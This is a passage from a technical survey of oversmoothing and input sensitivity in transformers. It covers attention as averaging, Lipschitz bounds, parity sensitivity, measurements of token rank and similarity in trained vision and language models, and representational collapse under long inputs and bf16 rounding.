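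Suppose each token's new value is half its old value plus half a weighted average of all four tokens, with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The deviations from the weighted mean still halve in every layer, but the stationary weights are now 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Adding 0.4 to the first token eventually moves all tokens by 0.28, while adding it to any other token moves them by only 0.04. The standard deviation of independent noise falls only to $\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2} = 0.72$ of its original size, compared with 0.5 under equal weights. Two networks can therefore smooth at the same rate but remove different amounts of noise.

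With the mask used in text-generating models, repeated averaging with positive weights on all earlier tokens draws every token to the first, as in the earlier two-token example. The first token's stationary weight is therefore 1 and all others are 0, so any disturbance of the first token reaches every token at full strength, and later tokens have no influence.

Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, measures a disturbance by the largest shift in any one token and proves that averaging with any fixed attention weights cannot increase it. The value matrix and the residual connection can still enlarge the disturbance.

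### Does dependence on the input make a model fragile?

Nguyen, Uribe and colleagues (*PIDformer*, 2024) use the same limit to argue that attention is inherently fragile. They describe a stack of layers as a continuous-time process, $V'(t) = AV(t) - V(t)$, where $V(t)$ holds the value vectors and starts at $V_0$. They hold $A$ fixed, arguing that attention matrices in deep transformers change little after the first layers. The process converges to a rank-one state that depends on $V_0$. They conclude that any perturbation of the input changes the output, and that the solution is therefore "non-robust".

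The argument establishes rank collapse but not fragility. The final state is the weighted mean $u^\top V_0$, so it cannot move further than the most disturbed token did. Some disturbances do not move it at all: in the equal-weight example, adding 0.4 to one token and subtracting 0.4 from another leaves the limit at 4. A useful classifier's final state has to depend on $V_0$, because otherwise the classifier would give the same answer to every picture.

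Their remedy is to add a term that pulls the tokens back towards a scaled copy of the input, $\lambda_P(\beta V_0 - V)$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. This is the P, or proportional, part of a PID controller, a standard device in control engineering. The final state becomes

$$\beta\, G\, V_0, \qquad G = \lambda_P\big((1+\lambda_P)I - A\big)^{-1}$$

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a perturbation of size at most $\bar\epsilon$ changes this state by at most $\beta\bar\epsilon$, so a small enough $\beta$ makes the change as small as desired. However, $\beta$ shrinks the signal by the same factor. The matrix $G$ has non-negative entries and rows that sum to one, so multiplying by it also averages, and without $\beta$ the guarantee would be no better than plain attention's.

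The ImageNet experiments use $\lambda_P = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$. With these values and the equal-weight matrix, the four tokens settle at about 0.22, 0.34, 0.46 and 0.58. Adding 0.4 to the first token moves its settled value by 0.028, compared with 0.1 under plain averaging. But the mean has fallen from 4 to 0.4, and if a later layer scales it back to 4, the shift becomes 0.28. The controlled system keeps the differences between tokens, as intended, and it also keeps more of the local disturbance than plain averaging does.

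The complete controller also has an integral term, which accumulates past gaps between $V$ and $\beta V_0$. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this system is stable and call it robust to corrupted inputs. But when they differentiate the integral, they omit the contribution of $\beta V_0$, so their printed equation drives every token to zero whatever the input. With the missing term restored, the final state is $\beta V_0$, a scaled copy of the input with no noise removed. Stability here means that the system settles into a final state, but that state can contain any amount of noise. Their trained model withstood attacks better than its baseline, but these proofs do not explain why.

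### When the weights react to the disturbance

So far a disturbance has changed the values being averaged and left the weights alone. In a transformer it also changes queries and keys, and so the weights. Write the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ as $s_{ij} = x_i^\top M x_j$, where $M$ combines the query and key matrices, and let $\bar x_i = \sum_j A_{ij}x_j$ be the average that token $i$ receives. Leaving out the value matrix, which multiplies the whole expression, a small disturbance $\Delta x$ changes the output for token $i$ by

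$$\Delta y_i = \underbrace{\sum_j A_{ij}\,\Delta x_j}_{\text{averaging}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j A_{ij}\,(x_j - \bar x_i)\,\Delta s_{ij}}_{\text{reweighting}}, \qquad \Delta s_{ij} = \Delta x_i^\top M x_j + x_i^\top M\,\Delta x_j$$

This is the Jacobian of attention, which Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) write out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* The reweighting term contains the factor $x_j - \bar x_i$, so it is zero when all tokens are identical. Moving weight between identical tokens has no effect. Castin and colleagues note that in this case, with the identity as value matrix, the layer's local Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, however long the input.

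Here smoothing does remove a source of sensitivity. If the distances between tokens halve while the attention weights stay roughly the same, the part of the reweighting that comes from a change in the receiving token $x_i$ falls to about a quarter, because it depends on the covariance of the tokens. The part that comes from changes in the tokens $x_i$ attends to falls to about half.

The same factor makes attention very sensitive when tokens are far apart. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. A simple case illustrates their argument. Each token is a single number, and the score between two tokens is their product. If the tokens are 0, $-10$ and 10, the token at 0 has a score of 0 with every token, so it gives each a weight of 1/3 and receives the average, 0. Raising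 it to 0.01 changes its scores to about 0, $-0.1$ and 0.1, which shifts weight towards the token at 10 and raises the average to 0.67. The averaging term contributes only 0.003 of that increase. The output changes 67 times as much as the input. The variance of the tokens determines this ratio, so with tokens at $\pm 100$ it would be about 6,700.

The output still stays within the range of the tokens, but a small change in the input can move it across that range. Kim and colleagues propose basing the scores on the squared distance between query and key instead, with the same matrix for both. Distant tokens then lose weight exponentially, which outweighs their contribution to the variance, so the Lipschitz constant is finite for any given number of tokens.

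How easily do weights shift in the first place? Emadi gives an exact answer for the softmax. If no score moves by more than a small amount $\eta$, the absolute changes in the weights of one row add up to at most $\theta\eta$ (at the usual softmax temperature of 1), where

$$\theta(p) = 4\max_S\; p(S)\,\big(1-p(S)\big)$$

and $p(S)$ is the total weight on a set $S$ of tokens. The factor $\theta$ measures how evenly the weights can split into two groups. Equal weights on four tokens give 1, the maximum. So do the weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, since a 0.4 and a 0.1 make up half. Only a dominant token lowers it much: with 90% of the weight on one token, $\theta$ is 0.36.

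In the four-token example, if all tokens start with equal weight, raising the scores of 5 and 7 by 0.1 and lowering those of 1 and 3 by 0.1 moves five percentage points of weight from the lower pair to the upper pair. The pairs average 2 and 6, so the output rises by 0.2. After six layers of smoothing, the same shift in weight raises the output by only 0.003, because the token values are much closer together.

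Emadi also measured $\theta$ early in the training of GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters, in three runs with normalisation before attention. The average largest weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174 over 2,000 updates, but the median lower bound on $\theta$ stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer. In the middle layer, the most concentrated rows had largest weights approaching 0.9 and much lower sensitivity. These models had seen only 131 million tokens, so the result may not hold for fully trained ones.

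*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) analyses how random noise affects one attention layer with very long vectors and an unstructured query-key matrix. In this setting, each output token attends almost entirely to a single input token. The layer's stability equals a linear layer's stability multiplied by the probability that the noise doesn't change which input token is selected. If the selected token changes, the output comes from an unrelated token.

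### Bounded inputs and long inputs

Normalisation rules out Kim's unlimited case in practice, because it keeps the vectors that enter attention within some radius $R$. For such inputs Castin and colleagues prove

$$\mathrm{Lip} \le \sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|M\|^2R^4(4n+1) + n}$$

This upper bound grows like $\sqrt n$ with the number of tokens $n$, and so does the worst case. With the identity as value matrix and $n$ not astronomically large, some input has a local Lipschitz constant of at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$, which is 7 for 197 tokens. Castin and colleagues found that a quantity no larger than $\|M\|R^2$ is between about 100 and 1,000 in BERT and GPT-2. Even if $\|M\|R^2$ is only 100, the upper bound for 197 tokens is near 4,900, far above the lower bound of 7.

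The $\sqrt n$ comes from heavily attended tokens. If all $n$ tokens attend to the same one, a shift of $\delta$ in that token moves every output by $\delta$. Castin and colleagues measure change by the square root of the summed squares, which gives $\sqrt n\,\delta$. Emadi's measure gives $\delta$, so Emadi's bound for bounded inputs has no term for length. A classifier that reads one token, or the mean of all tokens, also receives a shift of $\delta$. For these readouts, the $\sqrt n$ that comes from averaging overstates the effect of the disturbance.

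One of Castin's worst-case constructions shows that tokens can look almost collapsed by the measures of oversmoothing and still be sensitive to a change in one of them. It places one token at $Ru$ and all others at $\tfrac{R}{2}u$, where $u$ is a fixed direction. All tokens point the same way, so token similarity and effective rank are both 1. With $n = 100$ tokens, the frequency ratio is only about 0.1. But if $R is large enough, nearly all the attention goes to the single longer token, and the local Lipschitz constant grows like $\sqrt n$.

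Castin and colleagues measured slower growth on ordinary text. They fed passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news collection through single attention layers of BERT and an untrained GPT-2. The local Lipschitz constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$. In trained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because the length of the token vectors after normalisation varied with the length of the passage.

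Normalisation divides by the spread of a token's coordinates, so it magnifies changes when that spread is small. It maps $(5.00, 5.02)$ to $(-1, 1)$ and $(5.02, 5.00)$ to $(1, -1)$, which turns a change of 0.02 per coordinate into a change of 2. Emadi bounds the amplification by the largest learned scale divided by $\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant added to the variance. With the common choice $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and a scale of 1, the bound is a factor of 316.

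Multiplying upper bounds on the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound for the whole network, but it can be far too pessimistic. Emadi gives an example in which successive layers alternately add and subtract a fraction $a$ of their input. The usual bound for a layer with a residual connection is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of what the layer adds. This bound does not depend on the sign, so it is $1 + a$ for every layer. For $a = 0.5$ and twelve layers, the bounds multiply to 130, while the chain shrinks a disturbance to 0.18 of its size. Emadi's revised paper also withdraws an earlier claim about how sensitivity scales with depth, after reviewers found an error. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning (2026)* still lists standard attention as only locally Lipschitz, with bounds that grow with input length and size.

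### Margin divided by sensitivity

Let $m$ be the margin at a given input and $K$ the margin's Lipschitz constant around that input. A disturbance of size $r$ can reduce the margin by at most $Kr$, so the answer is safe against every disturbance with

$$r < \frac{m}{K}$$

If smoothing multiplies the margin by $a$ and the Lipschitz constant by $b$, the guaranteed radius changes by the factor $a/b$, so it grows only if sensitivity falls by a larger factor than the margin. If the Lipschitz constant holds only within some region around the input, the guarantee covers only disturbances that stay inside that region.

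The four tokens can show both outcomes. Suppose a classifier takes one token as input and outputs "yes" if the token's value is above a threshold. Before smoothing, the classifier depends only on that token, with a sensitivity of 1. After six layers of smoothing, its sensitivity to that token's starting value is 0.262.

| Token read, threshold | Margin before | Margin after | One-token change needed before | One-token change needed after |
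|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, threshold 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 5, threshold 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.52 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3, threshold 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.5 | 5.7 |

Averaging reduces sensitivity to the token by the same factor in every row. The classifier that reads 7 becomes easier to fool because the mean is weaker evidence for its answer than its own token was. For the classifier that reads 3, the mean is stronger evidence, so it becomes harder to fool.

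When all tokens change at once, smoothing leaves the sensitivity at 1, so the change needed to fool the classifier equals the margin. Smoothing makes the classifier that reads 5 harder to fool through one token, but it reduces the shift of all tokens needed to fool it from 1.5 to 0.52. Attacks with a budget per pixel can alter every patch, so protection against a change in one patch may not help much against them.

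In these linear examples, $m/K$ is the exact distance to a wrong answer. In a deep network, the available bounds on $K$ are usually much too large, so a smaller guaranteed radius doesn't prove that the model is more fragile.

### Functions that depend on every symbol

Low sensitivity is useful only when a change to the input should not change the output. In some tasks every symbol matters. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, where flipping any bit reverses the answer.

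Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, measure this by average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function, this is the number of positions where flipping the bit would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. Parity has average sensitivity $n$. Majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are ones, has about $\sqrt n$, since a single flip matters only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. The function that returns the first bit has average sensitivity 1.

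Averaging makes parity difficult even without oversmoothing. Hahn and Rofin cite work by Hahn (2020) and others which shows that, in a transformer without layer normalisation, flipping one bit of a string of length $n$ changes the output at any other position by at most $C/n$, where $C$ is a constant. If all attention scores stay below a fixed limit, no token can receive much more than a $1/n$ share of the attention, and a fixed number of layers cannot make up for this. Flipping a bit changes the parity, so the output must cross the decision boundary, which means that for both strings it lies within $C/n$ of that boundary. The model can still be correct, but its margin shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer.

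On its own, this bound would also make it hard for transformers to output the first bit of the input, which they learn to do easily. But attention scores can grow with the length of the input. If the first token's score exceeds the others by $\log n$, that token keeps about half the attention at any length. Layer normalisation can also get around the bound by magnifying a difference of order $1/n$ back to full size. Hahn and Rofin report that Chiang and Cholak (2022) used this to construct a transformer that computes parity, but could not find such a solution by training.

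To explain that failure, Hahn and Rofin prove that the amplification is necessary. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the combined magnification by all the normalisation steps, $H$ the number of heads, and $C$ now a constant that depends on the size of the weights. Then

$$C\cdot \mathbb{E}[B^2] \;\ge\; \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

For parity, the right side grows roughly like $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, so the weights or the magnification must grow with the input length. The right side is about seven times larger for 10,000 bits than for 100. For majority and the first bit, the right side stays bounded.

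Such large magnification also makes the model fragile to changes in its weights. Hahn and Rofin show that, for long inputs and sufficiently wide networks, a tiny random change to the weights of a transformer that computes parity substantially changes its output on average. Nearby weights usually compute functions that are much less sensitive to their input. Training therefore tends to miss the sensitive solutions, which biases transformers towards functions that depend on few symbols. This obstacle disappears if the model can write down intermediate results, because each step then depends on only a few symbols.

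This bias could help against typing errors but hurt when one word, such as "not", reverses the meaning of a sentence. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), who found that lower sensitivity correlates with better robustness. This correlation does not establish that smoothing between tokens caused either one. The theorems on parity don't depend on oversmoothing, since the $1/n$ limit applies even to a single attention layer whose tokens remain fully distinct.

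## Measurements inside trained models: how much token detail survives

Researchers have run trained models on ordinary inputs and measured the token vectors layer by layer, because the proofs do not settle what happens in a complete trained transformer. The vectors become more alike with depth in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, but not in some other models. Even tokens that look almost identical by one measure can still carry information that a later layer can use.

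### Image classifiers and BERT

Dovonon and colleagues credit Zhou, Kang and colleagues (2021) with first noticing smoothing in transformers, as rising similarity among the self-attention layers of deep vision models. Gong and colleagues (2021) and several other teams then reported that features grew more alike with depth, even in models with only 12 layers. Shi and colleagues (2022) reported the same effect in BERT and argued that the learned parameters of layer normalisation can cause it.

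Dovonon's team applied all three measures of oversmoothing to models that earlier work had used. In four ImageNet classifiers (ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-B and DeiT3-L), the measures moved towards collapse with depth, although the effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models and fell further only in the deeper ones. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, every measure moved away from collapse. A BERT trained for a day on The Pile, a large text collection, alternated between more and less smoothing.

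They also measured how much each type of layer changes the frequency ratio and the effective rank.

| Model | Ratio: normalisation | Ratio: attention | Ratio: feed-forward | Rank: normalisation | Rank: attention | Rank: feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR-100) | −0.07 | −0.17 | +0.43 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +5.2 |
| ViT-S | −0.13 | −0.12 | +0.18 | +15.0 | −15.5 | −13.4 |
| ViT-B | +0.16 | −0.54 | +0.06 | +10.4 | −10.2 | −10.3 |
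| DeiT-B | +0.34 | −0.96 | +0.26 | +12.4 | −14.3 | −8.8 |
| ViT-L | −0.36 | +0.01 | +0.62 | +17.7 | −18.7 | −17.3 |
| DeiT3-L | +0.81 | −1.01 | −0.60 | +19.2 | −16.9 | −21.1 |
| BERT (The Pile) | −0.92 | +0.99 | +0.91 | +6.1 | −5.9 | −6.5 |

Attention lowers the frequency ratio in five of the seven models and raises token similarity in all seven, by 0.04 to 0.26. Feed-forward layers raise the frequency ratio in six of them. These results fit the theory that attention smooths and that other parts of the model can counteract the smoothing.

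The rank columns are harder to interpret. In most of these models, attention and the feed-forward layer each lower the effective rank by about as much as normalisation raises it. These models normalise before each step, and the residual connection bypasses the normalisation. When the layer adds its result back to the unnormalised vectors, the rank may therefore drop only because the normalisation no longer applies. A feed-forward layer cannot mix tokens, so averaging across tokens can't explain its large negative numbers. The same effect may help explain why attention appears to sharpen BERT so strongly, since normalisation lowers the ratio by 0.92 and the next step raises it by about the same amount.

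*Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* confirms the ImageNet trend for the fastest variation from patch to patch, whose amplitude falls with depth. The fall is slow at first, which the paper attributes to early layers attending mostly to neighbouring patches. The researchers also labelled a quarter of the tokens high-frequency and a quarter low-frequency, then added random noise to one group at a time. Accuracy fell more when they added the noise to the high-frequency group.

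The labels come from subtracting $1/n$ from every attention weight and averaging over the tokens that receive information, which ranks tokens by how much attention they get. Noise in a heavily attended token spreads to many others whatever its frequency content, so the test does not show that the classifier relies mainly on the differences between tokens.

### Models retrained to smooth or sharpen

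To test their eigenvalue condition, Dovonon and colleagues trained models in which they could restrict the signs of the eigenvalues. They wrote the combined value and projection matrix as $H = V\Lambda V^{-1}$, with $\Lambda$ diagonal, and learned $V$ and $\Lambda$. Clipping the entries of $\Lambda$ to between −1 and 0 should make a model sharpen, and clipping to between 0 and 1 should make it smooth. The models were otherwise normal transformers, with several heads, normalisation, feed-forward layers and different weights in each layer.

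On CIFAR-100 the restriction worked by all three measures. Attention raised the frequency ratio by 0.42 and the effective rank by 4.8 in the sharpening model, and lowered them by 0.12 and 2.9 in the smoothing model. On The Pile, however, the sharpening model had lower token similarity but much the same frequency ratio and effective rank, and the smoothing model had a lower ratio and rank but much the same similarity.

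On ImageNet, the restriction had little effect on the frequency ratio or token similarity over the whole network, and in the attention layers it seemed to have the opposite of the intended effect. Attention raised the effective rank by 6.2 in the smoothing ViT-S and lowered it by 5.2 in the sharpening ViT-S. The frequency ratio and token similarity showed the same reversal.

Dovonon and colleagues suggest that negative normalisation weights could be the cause. Training can make the learned scale in layer normalisation negative. In the earlier example, a value eigenvalue of −0.5 multiplied the shared part by 0.5 and the differences by 0.9. If normalisation flips the sign of every coordinate before attention, the layer subtracts what it would have added. The factors become 1.5 and 1.1, so a layer built to sharpen smooths instead. If normalisation comes after the residual addition, it flips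 the whole sum, and the ratio between the two parts stays the same.

They showed both cases by applying a single layer to an image 128 times. With negative weights, normalising before attention reversed the intended effect. Normalising afterwards preserved it, though the sharpening layers tended to be unstable. They offer this only as a possible explanation for the ImageNet result.

The eigenvalues of ordinary trained models don't predict the outcome either. In the vision models they tend to be negative, which should favour sharpening, yet the ImageNet classifiers smooth. A few positive eigenvalues may have outweighed the negative ones, or negative normalisation weights may have reversed their effect. In the language models the eigenvalues are spread evenly around zero.

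### Language models with up to 32 billion parameters

Most of the models in Dovonon's study are small by current standards. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, measured 21 pretrained language models, six of them transformers with 1.3 to 32 billion parameters. They used 2,000-token inputs from seven datasets, including news, dialogue, scientific papers and government reports. They divided the effective rank by its maximum possible value, so 1 means all available directions are equally strong.

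| Transformer | Peak rank | Final rank | Final as % of peak | Final rank with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.329 | 0.321 | 96.5 | 0.214 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.383 | 0.349 | 90.1 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.470 | 0.444 | 93.3 | 0.213 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.525 | 0.486 | 91.4 | 0.231 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.576 | 0.527 | 89.5 | 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.571 | 0.372 | 63.2 | 0.554 |

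A final rank of 0.527 in Llama corresponds to roughly 1,050 directions for 2,000 tokens, which is far from collapse. On average, the transformers kept 87% of their peak rank. Nine state-space models, which carry information along the text in a running memory instead of using attention, kept only 55%, so the loss of token diversity late in the network is not specific to attention.

The last column gives the final rank after Hoang and colleagues replaced selected attention and feed-forward weights with random numbers from one distribution. The average fell from 0.416 to 0.233, and with two other distributions it fell to 0.073 and 0.100. Training had evidently moved these transformers away from the collapse that theory predicts for random weights. However, under the distribution in the table, Qwen's randomized version had a higher rank than its trained version.

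*ShiftRAG* (2026) reports less favourable results for models of similar size. In Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the covariance between the vectors of different tokens generally rose with depth, while the effective rank fell or stayed low in the deeper layers. This pattern was generally stronger in models trained for both retrieval and text generation than in the models they started from.

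The two studies disagree about two closely related versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One possible reason is that Hoang and colleagues include the last normalisation step in their final measurement. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) says this step probably causes a drop in token similarity at the last layer of Llama, Mistral and especially Pythia. Final rank may therefore depend partly on the normalisation as well as on what the layers preserved.

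Effective rank is also very sensitive to a single long vector. A hundred perpendicular tokens of length 1 have an effective rank of 100. If one of them grows to length 1,000, the effective rank falls to about 2, even though the other 99 are as distinct as before. Rescaling every token to the same length brings it back to 100. The same set of tokens can therefore have a low effective rank before normalisation and a high one afterwards.

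### What high similarity can hide

Suppose every token is the sum of one shared vector and a part of its own. If the individual parts are perpendicular to the shared vector and to each other, and each is $r$ times as long as the shared vector, the cosine between any two tokens is

$$\cos = \frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

At a similarity of 0.9, each vector's individual part is a third as long as the shared vector, and at 0.99 it is a tenth as long. Subtracting the mean removes the high similarity.

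*On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) measured vectors that summarise a graph and enter a language model alongside the words. Across inputs, these vectors had a cosine of 0.985 to 0.998, and the part specific to each input was 4–12% as long as the shared mean. These figures closely match the formula above, which gives 0.998 for 4% and 0.986 for 12%. The mean was 22 to 97 times as long as an ordinary word's vector, so even 4% of the shortest mean is nearly the length of a word's vector. These are input vectors rather than late-layer tokens, but they show that vectors with a cosine close to 1 can still have differences that are not small in absolute terms.

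*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) measures cosine similarity only after accounting for shifts in the mean, and treats loss of rank as a separate kind of collapse. But subtracting the mean does not remove a second dominant direction or distinguish useful differences from random ones.

The measures agree best when a network is close to complete collapse. *KiteNorm* (2026), a study of transformers that normalise after the residual addition, found that the average correlation between tokens behaved much like other measures of rank collapse. In less extreme cases, the measures can differ a lot. In Everett's example of untrained feed-forward networks with 256-dimensional vectors, the strongest direction held 70% of the total squared size, but the remaining 30% was spread over so many other directions that the effective rank stayed near half the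 width.

A small geometric change does not imply a small effect on the answer. Many studies judge a layer's importance by the cosine between its input and its output. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compared this measure with the accuracy lost by removing the layer, and found that cosine over- or underestimated the layer's importance in more than 90% of cases. This cosine compares a vector with its own later version, not one token with another, but the same caution applies to both. Zhang and Papyan improve transformers with Laplacian heads, which smooth the tokens further, so less similarity between tokens is not always better.

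### What probes can still read

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors while the model stays unchanged. If the probe can predict a property of the input from a late layer's vectors, that layer still contains information about the property, even if its token vectors look very similar.

Hoang and colleagues tested whether a probe could locate an answer in the input using only the last token's vector. In one task, the input held 35 key-value pairs, and the probe predicted which of 11 possible positions held the requested pair. In the other, the input held 13 documents, and the probe predicted which of seven possible positions held the document with the answer. The probe could succeed only if the model had carried the location into the last token's vector. Random guessing would be correct 9.1% of the time in the first task and 14.3% in the second.

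| Transformer | Pairs: best layer | Pairs: last layer | Documents: best layer | Documents: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 89.7% | 62.1% | 65.0% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 99.8% | 85.9% | 63.9% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100.0% | 99.8% | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

In transformers, state-space models and mixed models, information about location usually peaked in the middle third of the network and then declined. Effective rank is a poor guide to how much of it survived. Among the six transformers, Qwen kept the smallest share of its peak rank but lost the least accuracy on the documents. GPT-Neo-1.3B kept 96.5% of its peak rank but lost more than half its accuracy on the same task.

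Mamba2, a state-space model, and Mamba2Attn, which adds some attention layers to the same design, both have 2.7 billion parameters. On the key-value task, both ended with only 10–12% of their peak rank, but the probe on the last layer scored 55.1% for Mamba2 and 90.8% for Mamba2Attn. A linear probe for 11 positions needs at most ten directions, so a model can lose most of its rank and still keep those directions. Within a single transformer, though, layers with higher rank tended to give better probe accuracy on this task.

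Grammatical information also survives to the last layer of at least one small model. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) measured how strongly part of speech structures the vectors at that layer in a language model with 125 million parameters. The effect was 0.072 after rescaling every coordinate to a common spread and 0.074 without rescaling, so a few unusually large coordinates did not produce it. The share of structure due to part of speech changed once the final matrix had turned the vectors into word scores. That matrix amplifies some directions more than others, so a small difference in the last layer can have a larger effect on the output.

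A probe can read information that the model does not use. Hoang and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2024), who found that transformers can encode where the relevant information is and still fail to use it in their answers. The location probe also reads only one vector, so it reveals little about the other tokens, and it does not show whether two nearly identical texts end in distinguishable vectors. All these probes concern text, so they do not show how much of a patch's texture or position survives in the late layers of a vision transformer.

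### When a network does collapse

In extreme cases, the loss of detail does serious damage. Everett trained networks without attention on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied their depth and the scale of their initial weights. With normalisation before each block, the effective rank of the Jacobian at the start of training stayed above 20% of the width, and every combination trained successfully. With normalisation after the residual addition, it fell to 1–2% in the deeper networks with larger initial weights, and accuracy dropped towards the 10% expected from guessing.

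Low rank in the vectors themselves did less harm. Everett also built networks with one weight matrix per block instead of two. Before training, these networks' vectors for different inputs had an effective rank of only about two. With normalisation before each block, their accuracy was within one percentage point of the two-matrix networks' at every depth up to 1,000. As Everett points out, CIFAR-10 is an easy task, so the result may not carry over to harder ones.

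In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained 48-layer transformer language models that normalise after the residual addition. They measured the share of the tokens' squared size that lies in their common mean. This share is $1/(1+f^2)$, where $f$ is the frequency ratio, so at a share of 0.99 the tokens' differences from the mean are still about a tenth of its size.

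At the start of training, each token in these models attends almost equally to all earlier tokens, so the part that all token vectors share grows from layer to layer. Removing this equal averaging from the attention weights stopped the growth. In the runs that collapsed, the vectors entering each normalisation step grew longer during training. Normalisation divides the gradient by this length, so the gradient shrank on its way back to the early layers, and updates to those layers could no longer correct the problem. The collapsed models did little better than predicting each word by its overall frequency in the training text, which is the best a model can do if its token vectors are indistinguishable.

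Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tested whether an extra term in the training loss could reverse such a collapse. They used language models with 12 or 24 layers and 9 to 11 million parameters. After 1,500 training steps, they gradually reduced the strength of the residual connections from 1 to 0.02, and the tokens collapsed. They measured the collapse by the stable rank after subtracting the mean. This is the total squared size of the token differences divided by the squared size of their strongest direction. A value of 1 means all the differences lie along one line.

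The collapsed models had a loss of 7.55 to 7.63, about the same as the 7.64 of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. None of them recovered after 4,000 more training steps. Hofmann and Mäder then added loss terms that reward a higher rank, while keeping the residual connections weak. They tried one kind whose gradient vanishes as the rank approaches 1 and another whose gradient does not. Neither kind worked in any of the eight collapsed networks of the main study, although the second produced a gradient about 9% as large as that of the main task.

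In almost every network, the task gradient on the query and key weights, which had to change, was below one millionth, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. This is the vanishing gradient that Noci and colleagues derived for untrained networks. The added loss term raised the rank in the first layers, but the later layers removed the differences between tokens again.

Restoring the residual connections to full strength reversed the collapse in all 18 networks of the main study and its replication. The tokens collapsed when the strength fell to 0.02–0.03, but when Hofmann and Mäder gradually raised it again, the 24-layer networks recovered only at full strength (1.00). With the residual connections intact, neither stronger weight decay nor larger initial weights caused a collapse. A burst of very high learning rates did, but at 16 times the normal rate, all eight networks later recovered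 their rank without intervention.

Recovering the rank did not fully restore the models' predictions. Among the 42 networks that regained their rank after the residual connections came back, the median final loss was still 0.44 higher than a healthy network's at the same step, which corresponds to about 55% higher perplexity. Hofmann and Mäder note that the training time lost during the collapse may account for part of the gap.

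## Tests on language models with inputs that differ by one token

A language model that generates text predicts the next token using only the final layer's vector for the last input token. Because of the mask, only this token can attend to the whole input, so any information the prediction uses must reach this vector. The tests below compare this vector between two inputs that differ by one token, whereas the measurements above compared tokens within one input.

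A model shows harmful insensitivity if it ignores a one-token change that should alter its answer, such as an added "not", and harmful sensitivity if a harmless one-token edit, such as a typing error, changes its answer. These failures need separate tests, since a model that gives every input the same answer would pass any test for harmful sensitivity.

### Why a long input can hide one token

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, compare a sequence of $n$ tokens with the same sequence with its last token repeated. They prove that, for any fixed number of layers, the last vectors of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as $n$ grows, which they call representational collapse. The last vector can therefore lose information about the input. The proof assumes that all vectors and scores stay within fixed limits and that information about position fades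 to zero with distance.

A simplified layer shows why the last token's representations are nearly equal in long inputs. Suppose the tokens are $n-1$ zeros followed by a one, and the last token attends equally to all of them. It receives an average of $1/n$, or $2/(n+1)$ if the one appears twice. The residual connection adds the token's own value of 1 in both cases. The results are 1.0100 and 1.0198 for $n = 100$, and 1.0010 and 1.0020 for $n = 1{,}000$. The next layer starts from these nearly equal values, so the same argument applies to it. If the inputs ended in different tokens, the residual connection would preserve the difference, so the theorem needs a repeated token.

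Rounding can make nearly equal vectors exactly equal. Many language models compute in bf16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 1 and 2 are spaced $1/128$ (about 0.0078) apart. In bf16, the pair for 100 tokens becomes 1.0078 and 1.0234, but both numbers for 1,000 tokens become exactly 1. Without the large shared part, 0.0010 and 0.0020 would stay distinct, because the spacing is finer near zero.

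Rounding can also cause errors in lookups by position. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example in which rounding the position codes to bf16 makes a search for position 7 retrieve the symbol at position 6.

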